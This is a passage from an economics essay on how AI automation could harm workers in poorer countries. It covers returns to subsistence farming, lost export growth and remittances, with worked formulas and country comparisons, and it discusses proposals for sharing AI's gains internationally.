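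The argument depends heavily on counting AGI as labour. If AI is instead a tool that people use, it belongs in capital (K), and more of it raises wages, as looms and railways eventually did. The reply is that AGI, unlike a loom, by definition needs nobody to run it. The argument also depends on the size of c, the share of income that goes to land and other natural resources. That share is small in rich economies today, which suggests that land would hold wages back only after an enormous expansion of AI.

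Smith makes a different case for high wages, based on comparative advantage. Suppose an AI could produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, or $2,000 as an engineer with the same computing power, while a human doctor produces $200. Using the AI as a doctor gives up $1,000 of value, so the human keeps the job. Barnett answers that comparative advantage guarantees only that people can find something useful to do, not that it will pay enough to live on. Smith partly agrees. His argument works if a shortage limits AI without limiting people, as a shortage of chips would, but fails if the shortage is of land or energy, which people also need.

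Workers do better in other economic models. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* argues that wages rise in the simplest models of full automation because people gain from trading with machines, much as Italians earn more than they would if they were the only people on Earth. It also accepts that wages could fall to zero if other inputs are scarce. In Restrepo's model, wages stay positive, but no worker earns more than the cost of replacing her with computing power. He lists feeding people among the tasks that AI would probably take over, because the economy cannot keep growing without those tasks.

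If the optimists are right, most families with small plots would have better options than farming and could retire to their land. The land could be their most valuable possession if Barnett is right. A family that keeps its title does reasonably well either way, although it gives up the money a sale would raise for a move to the city.

### Farm automation in 2026

*Meet the First U.S. Farmer to Plant His Entire Crop Autonomously* (Morgan, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 Quint Pottinger, who farms 2,000 acres (about 800 hectares) in Kentucky, became the first American farmer to plant his whole crop without a driver. He checked the cameras at six in the morning, and the tractor planted until around midnight. Three years of drought had already made him cut fertiliser, equipment and employees. A kit that fits onto an ordinary tractor let him use a smaller, cheaper machine. A person still drove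 the combine at harvest.

Most farmers do not yet use driverless tractors. FarmingUK's *Driverless tractors promise farm savings but hurdles remain, report finds* (2026) summarises a study by Hexagon, which sells positioning equipment for these tractors and so has reason to be optimistic. The study nonetheless found that high prices, poor mobile coverage, a shortage of skills and farmers' doubts are slowing sales. Hexagon expects hybrids to come first, with the farmer driving to the field and then letting the tractor work alone. American farmers are becoming more interested, according to AG Information Network of the West's *Ag Trade Mission to Vietnam and Farmers Warming Up to Autonomy* (2026), but cost and uncertain returns keep adoption fairly low.

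Robots for other kinds of work are spreading faster. The International Federation of Robotics' *117,000 Transport and logistics' robots lead as top application* (2026) reports that shipments of professional service robots rose 24% in 2025 to almost 250,000, nearly half of them for moving goods.

Drones are the exception on small farms. DJI Agriculture (2026), the largest maker, reports having more than 600,000 farm drones in over 100 countries and regions. They mostly spray crops and spread seed or fertiliser, and can fly over terraces that tractors can't reach. In 2024 Chinese farm drones covered more than 173 million hectares, according to FreshPlaza's *China reports global growth in agricultural drone use*. That is more than China's total arable land, so they must have treated many fields more than once. The industry estimates that this gave work to nearly 500,000 people, or about one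 for every 350 hectares covered.

### Small plots and low wages

Pottinger's farm is more than 1,300 times the size of the median farm in lower-middle-income countries, which is 0.6 hectares. An eight-row planter like his is about six metres wide. It would cover a square 0.6-hectare plot in 13 short passes, turning after each one, and then have to be moved to the next plot, perhaps along a footpath. Many small plots are not square, and many families grow beans between the maize or leave trees standing in the field.

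Low wages make machines even harder to justify. An automated lettuce thinner cuts the work from 7.31 hours an acre to 2.03, according to Christiaensen and colleagues. That saves a farm about $95 an acre at $18 an hour, but about $2 at the 300 rupees a day that men earned in the northern Indian villages described earlier. A family saves nothing if it already has a returned daughter with little to do in the slack months.

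In 2020, Christiaensen and colleagues expected small farms to gain more from basic machines such as small tractors and rice transplanters. Farmers can hire these machines instead of buying them. In China, families increasingly pay specialists to plough and harvest, and a Nigerian app called Hello Tractor lets smallholders book a tractor with a driver. Even a cheap, useful machine can fail to spread. Few farms in India adopted mechanical rice transplanters, and one study attributed this to women having little say in household decisions.

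Farm machines do not always displace workers. In African countries where farmers had been cultivating little of the available land, tractors let them plant more of it, and some hired more people as a result. In other African countries, including Egypt and South Africa, machines displaced workers. The outcome depends largely on whether there is spare land to plough, and crowded districts, where most returning workers would go, have little.

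Robots that could weed and harvest any plot cheaply would be a bigger threat to tenants than to owners. Many landlords let out fields because hiring and supervising labourers is difficult. A landlord with robots could take the fields back and keep the whole crop. A family that owned its plot could hire the robots or farm without them, and would still have the harvest.

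## How the economic harm from AI would be spread between countries

AI job losses would probably cost rich countries the most money. Poorer countries would lose a smaller share of their jobs, but the people who lost them would have less to live on, and farming families who had never worked in a city would bear part of the loss. The largest loss could be slower growth, which would not show up in job counts. If AI takes over the export work that has drawn people off farms, poorer countries may grow more slowly for decades.

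### Adding up the harm

The harm to a country has three parts. The direct loss is what displaced workers lose when they go from earning a city wage to farming. Dilution is what existing farmers lose when they share the land with newcomers. Lost growth is the income people would have gained if workers had kept moving into better-paid jobs.

A short formula covers the direct loss and dilution:

harm = x × ln(c_u / c_f) + s × ½ × ln(1 + r)

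Here x is the share of all workers who return to farming, c_u and c_f are what a worker consumes in the city and on the farm, s is the farm share, and r is the proportional rise in the farm workforce. The natural logarithm, ln, measures losses in proportion to income, so halving a porter's consumption counts the same as halving a banker's. The ½ comes from the square-root rule used earlier for output per farm worker.

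Suppose 46% of a country's workers farm, city workers consume twice as much as farm workers, and 5% of the 54% who don't farm return to the land. Those returning are 2.7% of all workers, so the direct loss is 0.027 × 0.693, or 0.019. They increase the farm workforce by 5.9%, so the loss from dilution is 0.46 × ½ × ln(1.059), or 0.013. The total of 0.032 is equivalent to every worker losing about 3% of their consumption. About two-fifths of this loss falls on people who never had a city job.

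How the harm is split between displaced workers and farming families depends on how much better off city workers were. If city workers consumed four times as much as farm workers, farming families would bear about a quarter of the total harm. If city workers consumed only 40% more, which is close to India's average gap after adjusting for prices, farming families would bear about three-fifths, more than the displaced workers.

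The formula assumes that every displaced worker finds a farm and that all farms share the newcomers equally. It also leaves out the money that city workers used to send home. In the previous section's family budget, losing that money cost the farm far more than the extra person did. The burden on villages is therefore probably heavier than the formula's estimate.

Lost growth can easily exceed both of the other parts. The World Bank reports that services such as finance and information technology provided only 2% of Kenya's jobs but 19% of its growth between 2006 and 2019. Suppose an economy would have grown by 5% a year, and AI removed a fifth of that growth by closing off services like these. After 20 years, output would be 17% lower than otherwise, a loss of 0.19 on the formula's scale. That is about six times the harm of 0.032 in the worked case. The true loss would be smaller, because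 some of the workers would find other productive work. But even if growth slowed by only 0.16 percentage points a year, the loss after 20 years would equal the harm in the worked case.

### Four kinds of country

The next table applies the formula to four countries from the earlier table of farm shares, again assuming that 5% of non-farm workers return to farming and that city consumption is twice the farm level.

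| Country | Direct loss | Dilution | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.022 |
| India | 0.020 | 0.014 | 0.034 |
| Brazil | 0.032 | 0.018 | 0.050 |
| South Africa | 0.033 | 0.017 | 0.050 |

The totals are larger in Brazil and South Africa because 5% of non-farm workers is a bigger group where few people farm.

Current AI can displace few people in poor, mostly agrarian countries like Ethiopia or Mozambique. In *The Jagged Global Economy*, Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) calculated that white-collar work accounts for 5% of employment in Mozambique, while farmers and other skilled farm workers account for 73%. The few people who lose desk jobs there are more likely than most displaced workers to have a relative with a field. The greater danger is lost growth, because most of the population still needs a way out of farming.

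**Service exporters with large farm workforces.** India's technology services industry earned $283 billion last year and employs 5.8 million people, less than 1% of Indian workers, according to the newsletter Under Development. If all of them took up farming, India's farm workforce would grow by about 2%, and output per farm worker would fall by about 1%. The land could absorb them without much trouble, but their crops would not make up for the lost $283 billion.

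Brazil and South Africa are urbanised and have few small farms, so most displaced workers there could not return to farming, and the figures in the table describe something that would not happen. If one in five displaced Brazilians found a farm and the rest had to live on a quarter of what they used to consume, the total harm would rise from 0.050 to 0.062. If benefits and odd jobs let the rest keep half of their consumption, it would be only 0.036.

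How displaced workers fare in these countries therefore depends mainly on public benefits and informal work. Brazil's main cash benefit, Bolsa Família, pays poor families at least 600 reais (about $110) a month. South Africa pays 370 rand (about $20) a month to working-age adults with almost no income. About a third of South Africa's workforce was already unemployed in 2025, and many of the unemployed live with a parent or grandparent who draws a state pension. The family shares the pension as an Ethiopian family would share a harvest, so each extra person leaves less for the others. Elsewhere in Latin America, unemployment insurance mostly covers formal workers, and a street vendor who loses her customers gets nothing from it.

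In rich countries with large safety nets, hardly anyone has a farm to fall back on. White-collar work makes up 61% of employment in the United States, so AI could displace many more people there than in a poorer country. But rich countries' governments can tax a large workforce to pay benefits, which spreads each displaced worker's loss over millions of taxpayers. American benefits are small by rich-country standards, and most states stop paying unemployment insurance after six months.

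### Who loses most

Rich countries would lose the most wages in dollar terms. Murugan and colleagues report an average white-collar wage of $7,778 a month in the United States and $1,740 in India, after adjusting for India's lower prices. A larger share of jobs in rich countries is also at risk. But investors in rich countries own most of the leading AI companies, so a country such as the United States could lose the most wages and still come out ahead overall.

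Countries that depend on money sent home by migrants could lose the most relative to national income. Tajikistan received remittances worth 47.9% of its output in 2024. If remittances fell by a tenth, Tajik families would lose the equivalent of 4.8% of output, even if no one in Tajikistan lost a job. Remittances are worth about a quarter of output in Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador, and more than 80% of them come from the United States.

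Murugan and colleagues estimated this indirect risk by combining each country's own exposure with that of the countries its migrants work in. Tajikistan's own exposure is low, at the 21st percentile of the countries measured, but counting remittances made it comparable to that of a country at the 75th percentile. Estimated exposure also rose for 18 of 19 countries where remittances exceed a tenth of output.

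The method probably overstates the danger for now, because it assumes migrants are as exposed to AI as the average worker in the host country. Tajiks in Russia mostly work in construction, driving and cleaning, and current AI does little of that work. The estimates of remittances between countries also date from 2021, before Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine and the tighter migration rules of recent years.

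People with neither land nor benefits face the highest risk of destitution. A displaced worker in India can at least collect a grain ration. In most low-income countries, a worker who was born in the city and has lost touch with the family's village would probably get nothing from the state. AI may displace few such people, but each would be in more danger than a laid-off American who had earned ten times as much.

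### The case that poorer countries are shielded

Poorer countries have three protections against AI job losses: lower exposure, slower adoption and cheap labour.

The evidence for lower exposure is strong, at least for AI that does desk work. On Murugan and colleagues' scale, Luxembourg is the most exposed country, at 0.37, and Burundi is the least, at 0.14. Subsistence farmers, fishers and hunters each have little exposure, but there are so many of them that they account for nearly 70% of Burundi's score.

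Slower adoption protects lower-income countries less than it did with earlier technologies. According to the World Bank, the steam engine took about 80 years to reach them, electricity 40 and the internet 20. Middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. In the Bank's main projection, the share of people using AI in low- and middle-income countries rises more than tenfold in a decade, but the gap with rich countries still widens from 24 percentage points to 46 by 2035. A country that adopts AI slowly keeps some jobs for longer but misses out on higher productivity.

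Low wages protect workers from AI only while hiring them costs less than running the software. *Under Development* estimates that the cost of running AI at a fixed level of ability falls roughly 10- to 50-fold a year. If a human agent in India earns a twentieth of an American agent's wage, software that has just become cheap enough to replace the American must become 20 times cheaper to replace the Indian. At the slower rate, that takes about 16 months.

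This calculation leaves out the cost of fitting software into a business and checking its mistakes, which falls more slowly. Factory robots are not getting cheaper nearly as fast either, so low wages should protect garment workers for much longer than call-centre agents. Even where people keep their jobs, cheap software limits what they can charge. Hourly rates for translators on the freelance site Upwork fell by more than 20% after ChatGPT appeared.

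### The case that poorer countries lose most

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, argue that AI could make whole countries poorer while the world as a whole gets richer. In their model, a poor country has workers but no capital. Its workers make simple goods such as clothes, which it sells abroad to pay for food and other imports. Rich countries combine those goods with their capital to produce the world's output:

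Y = K^α × L^(1−α)

K is capital, which here includes the skills of educated workers, and L is unskilled labour. The exponent α is the share of income that goes to capital. Automation raises α because machines take over tasks that workers used to do.

Suppose there are three units of capital per worker and automation raises α from 0.4 to 0.5. World output rises by 12%, but labour's share of it falls from 60% to 50%, so wages fall by 7%. The poor country has only labour to sell, so its income also falls by 7%. Wages would rise in this example only if there were more than about six units of capital per worker, because the extra output would then outweigh labour's smaller share.

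This is a short-run result. Higher returns encourage more investment, and Korinek and Stiglitz show that under standard assumptions workers then gain in the long run if production needs only capital and labour. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land, workers may lose permanently. Whether land is scarce also divides economists on wages after AGI.

The bleakest example is a crowded country that sells factory goods and imports food. If machines abroad make the same goods more cheaply, factory wages could fall below what a worker needs to eat. The country would then have to feed people from its own land. Workers there would have the greatest need for subsistence farming, but it could support fewer of them than in other countries because the country has too little land, which is why it imported food.

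Later essays extend the argument to a country's future growth. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (2025) describes a development ladder from farming to factory work and then to services. South Korea climbed it by selling textiles, then steel and ships, then electronics. The essay argues that AI could automate the services that newer exporters hoped to sell, and make factories so expensive to equip that countries could no longer win orders by paying low wages.

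When a country loses export orders, its workers can also lose the chance to learn skills from foreign customers. Under Development describes an experiment in which researchers gave foreign orders to randomly chosen small rug workshops in Egypt. Those workshops reported profits 16–26% higher and learned to make better rugs on the same looms, because their customers demanded higher quality.

### What the evidence says about exports

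Exports began to create fewer jobs before generative AI existed. Bangladesh's garment exports tripled between 2010 and 2024, while employment in the industry stayed flat. In Britain, Sweden and Italy, manufacturing's share of jobs started to decline when income reached about $35,000 per person in today's dollars. In India and much of sub-Saharan Africa, the decline began at about $1,800. *Under Development* attributes the change to ordinary automation and competition from China.

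AI's effect is easier to see in services, mostly in hiring. India's largest IT firms recruited about 600,000 new graduates in the 2022 financial year and about 120,000 in 2025. The Philippine outsourcing industry added 135,000 jobs in 2023, 120,000 in 2024 and 80,000 in 2025. Part of India's decline is a correction after a pandemic hiring boom. But India's technology revenue is growing by 6% a year and its headcount by 2%, so each extra dollar of exports creates fewer jobs than before.

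However, research commissioned by the World Bank found that export jobs are more exposed to AI in rich countries than in poor ones. Ethiopia and Viet Nam export mainly farm and factory goods, and the workers who produce them have some of the least exposed jobs. Egypt, Ghana and Indonesia might gain export jobs. Better machine translation could also let people sell services to customers whose language they don't speak.

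Some developing countries are already earning money from the AI boom. Goods used to build AI, such as chips and electronics, rose from about 13% of world trade in 2023 to nearly 17% by the end of 2025. Low- and middle-income countries sell about a third of them. The five largest sellers in that group are China, Mexico, Malaysia, Viet Nam and Thailand, none of which is among the poorest countries.

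This evidence suggests that AI is making it harder for developing economies to export office services but has not yet shut them out of other export industries. AI Frontiers cites experts who think Bangladesh could lose as much as 60% of its garment jobs in 15 years, but that forecast depends on machines becoming able to handle cloth cheaply.

### The World Bank's hopeful view

The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) argues that poorer countries could achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century. In this view, AI displaces few people because it adds medical, teaching and farming expertise that a country never had. To benefit, countries need electricity, internet access, trained staff and data in local languages.

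In the Bank's most optimistic scenario, AI raises the rate at which developing economies can grow in the 2020s from 4.1% a year to 4.9%. In rich economies, the rate triples from 1.2% to 3.6%. If those gains lasted ten years, output would be about 8% higher in developing economies than without AI, and about 26% higher in rich ones.

Poorer countries would still grow faster than rich ones, but their lead would shrink from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3, and faster population growth would offset much of the remaining lead. The World Bank's figures suggest that AI would make poorer countries richer but slow their catch-up with rich ones. The projections assume current exposure and adoption rates. They would be too low if poorer countries adopted AI quickly, and too high if cheaper robots abroad took factory orders away from them.

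Gains within a country may also go to people who were already doing well. In a trial of an AI business mentor for small firms in Kenya, the stronger firms improved but the weaker ones did worse, partly because their owners followed generic advice that didn't suit their businesses. A family that has just lost its city income and wants to open a shop is more like the weaker group.

Demombynes, Langbein and Weber take a gloomier view than the World Bank's press release in their blog post for the Bank, *From predictions to practice*. They warn that if productivity gains stay in rich countries, automation and the return of factories to those countries could undermine export-led growth.

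### What else poorer countries could sell

A follow-up essay by Under Development considers exports that could replace factory goods and office services. A good replacement has to earn foreign currency, employ a lot of people and make them more productive over time, and none of the candidates does all three.

- **Training AI.** Tens of thousands of people in Nairobi, Manila and elsewhere label images or rate chatbot answers. The work needs little training, so firms can easily move it to cheaper places. In the Philippine city of Cagayan de Oro, pay per task halved after 2022.
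- **Food.** Kenya's cut-flower industry earns over $800 million a year and employs more than 100,000 people. But people buy only so much food and so many flowers, so as farms become more productive, they tend to need fewer workers.
- **Tourism.** Africa earned $42.6 billion from visitors in 2024, about a seventh of what India earns from technology services. A hotel cannot serve many more guests per worker each year without becoming a worse hotel.
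- **Data centres.** Even a very large one employs only 100 to 200 people.
- **Migration.** Remittances to poorer countries reached about $654 billion in 2024. A worker from the median country studied earns roughly four times as much in the United States as an otherwise similar worker at home.

The essay presents migration as the most promising option, especially for nurses and carers, but migration depends on politics in rich countries. Britain recruited more than 220,000 foreign care workers after 2022, then closed the route to new applicants from abroad in 2025, when the sector still had over 100,000 vacancies. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* predicts that such restrictions will tighten if AI reduces the demand for workers in rich countries, because the main economic case for immigration would weaken.

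Farming is the only option on this list that already employs hundreds of millions of people. If better jobs stop appearing, more young people will stay in farming because they can't find other work, as many rural Indian women seem to have done since 2018.

### How low job losses can hide large harm

A government that counts only layoffs could miss the damage AI does to its country. If India's IT firms hired 480,000 fewer graduates in a year because of AI, the drop would not count as layoffs. Some of the graduates they didn't hire would find other work, and others would help on a parent's farm, where the official survey might count them as employed.

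The jobs at stake are also few but well paid. White-collar workers are 14% of India's workforce but earn 30.4% of its wages, according to Murugan and colleagues. If one white-collar job in ten disappeared, India would lose 1.4% of its jobs but about 3% of its wages. Many of these jobs have been a first step into formal work, particularly for women. Dawn's *Study highlights uneven global impact of generative artificial intelligence on jobs* describes the danger of a "white-collar bypass", in which countries grow without creating many of the office jobs that helped people move up.

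The economic harm from AI may be worst in countries that have many educated young people and little farming to fall back on. Youth unemployment exceeds 25–30% in parts of the Middle East and North Africa and is concentrated among graduates. Egypt, Jordan and Morocco have all tried to build service export industries. If foreign companies stop sending them work, the graduates who would have done it will stay unemployed, and the statistics will not separate this harm from the unemployment that already existed.

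Better warning signs would include the number of graduates that exporters hire, the rates freelancers can charge, and remittances. Surveys of what rural families eat and spend would also show whether each person has less because displaced workers have returned to share the farm's output. Employment figures don't measure this.

### Sharing the gains from AI

In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, the gains from automation are large enough to compensate the losers. Suppose that in the example above, the poor country has half the world's unskilled workers and the rest of the world has the other half and all the capital. Automation cuts the poor country's income by 7% and raises the rest of the world's by about 20%. The rest of the world could cover the poor country's loss with about 15% of its gain.

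A government can redistribute income within its own country through taxes and benefits. No institution can do this between countries, and Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that governments would want one, since governments mainly look after their own citizens. The Argument points out that there is little precedent for large, lasting transfers from rich countries to poor ones. Several rich countries, including the United States and Britain, cut foreign aid in 2025.

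A country with a stake in the AI industry can tax it and use the money to support its displaced workers. AI Frontiers warns that countries without such a stake could lose their exports and have no such tax revenue. The poorest countries would also struggle to raise money in other ways, because much of their economy is informal and hard to tax.

Sharing matters most where people have neither a farm nor benefits to fall back on. In the Brazilian example, letting displaced workers keep half of their old consumption instead of a quarter cut the total harm by about two-fifths. In a village with spare land, relatives might provide much of that support, though outside money would still relieve them of the burden. The sums per family are small by rich-country standards. Replacing the migrant's remittances in the previous section would take $750 a year, which is less than 1% of the average American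 white-collar wage.

Korinek and Stiglitz propose letting countries tax the profits that global technology companies earn within their borders, and setting a worldwide minimum tax on capital. They also want looser patent and copyright rules for poorer countries, and say that a basic income is only truly universal if it covers everyone in the world. They think it is in rich countries' own interest to agree, because poorer countries might turn against trade if it brought them only losses.

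Cheap or free AI tools are another way to share the gains, and the easiest, since software costs little to copy. A good medical chatbot could save a family that has returned to farming a long journey to a clinic, but it would not replace the wage that paid for food and school fees.

Sharing income between countries would not guarantee that it reached ordinary people. The Argument warns that countries left with little to sell except natural resources could suffer a severe "resource curse", in which whoever controls the government collects the income and has no need to share it. In such a country, donors would do better to pay families directly, as in the Kenyan cash trials.
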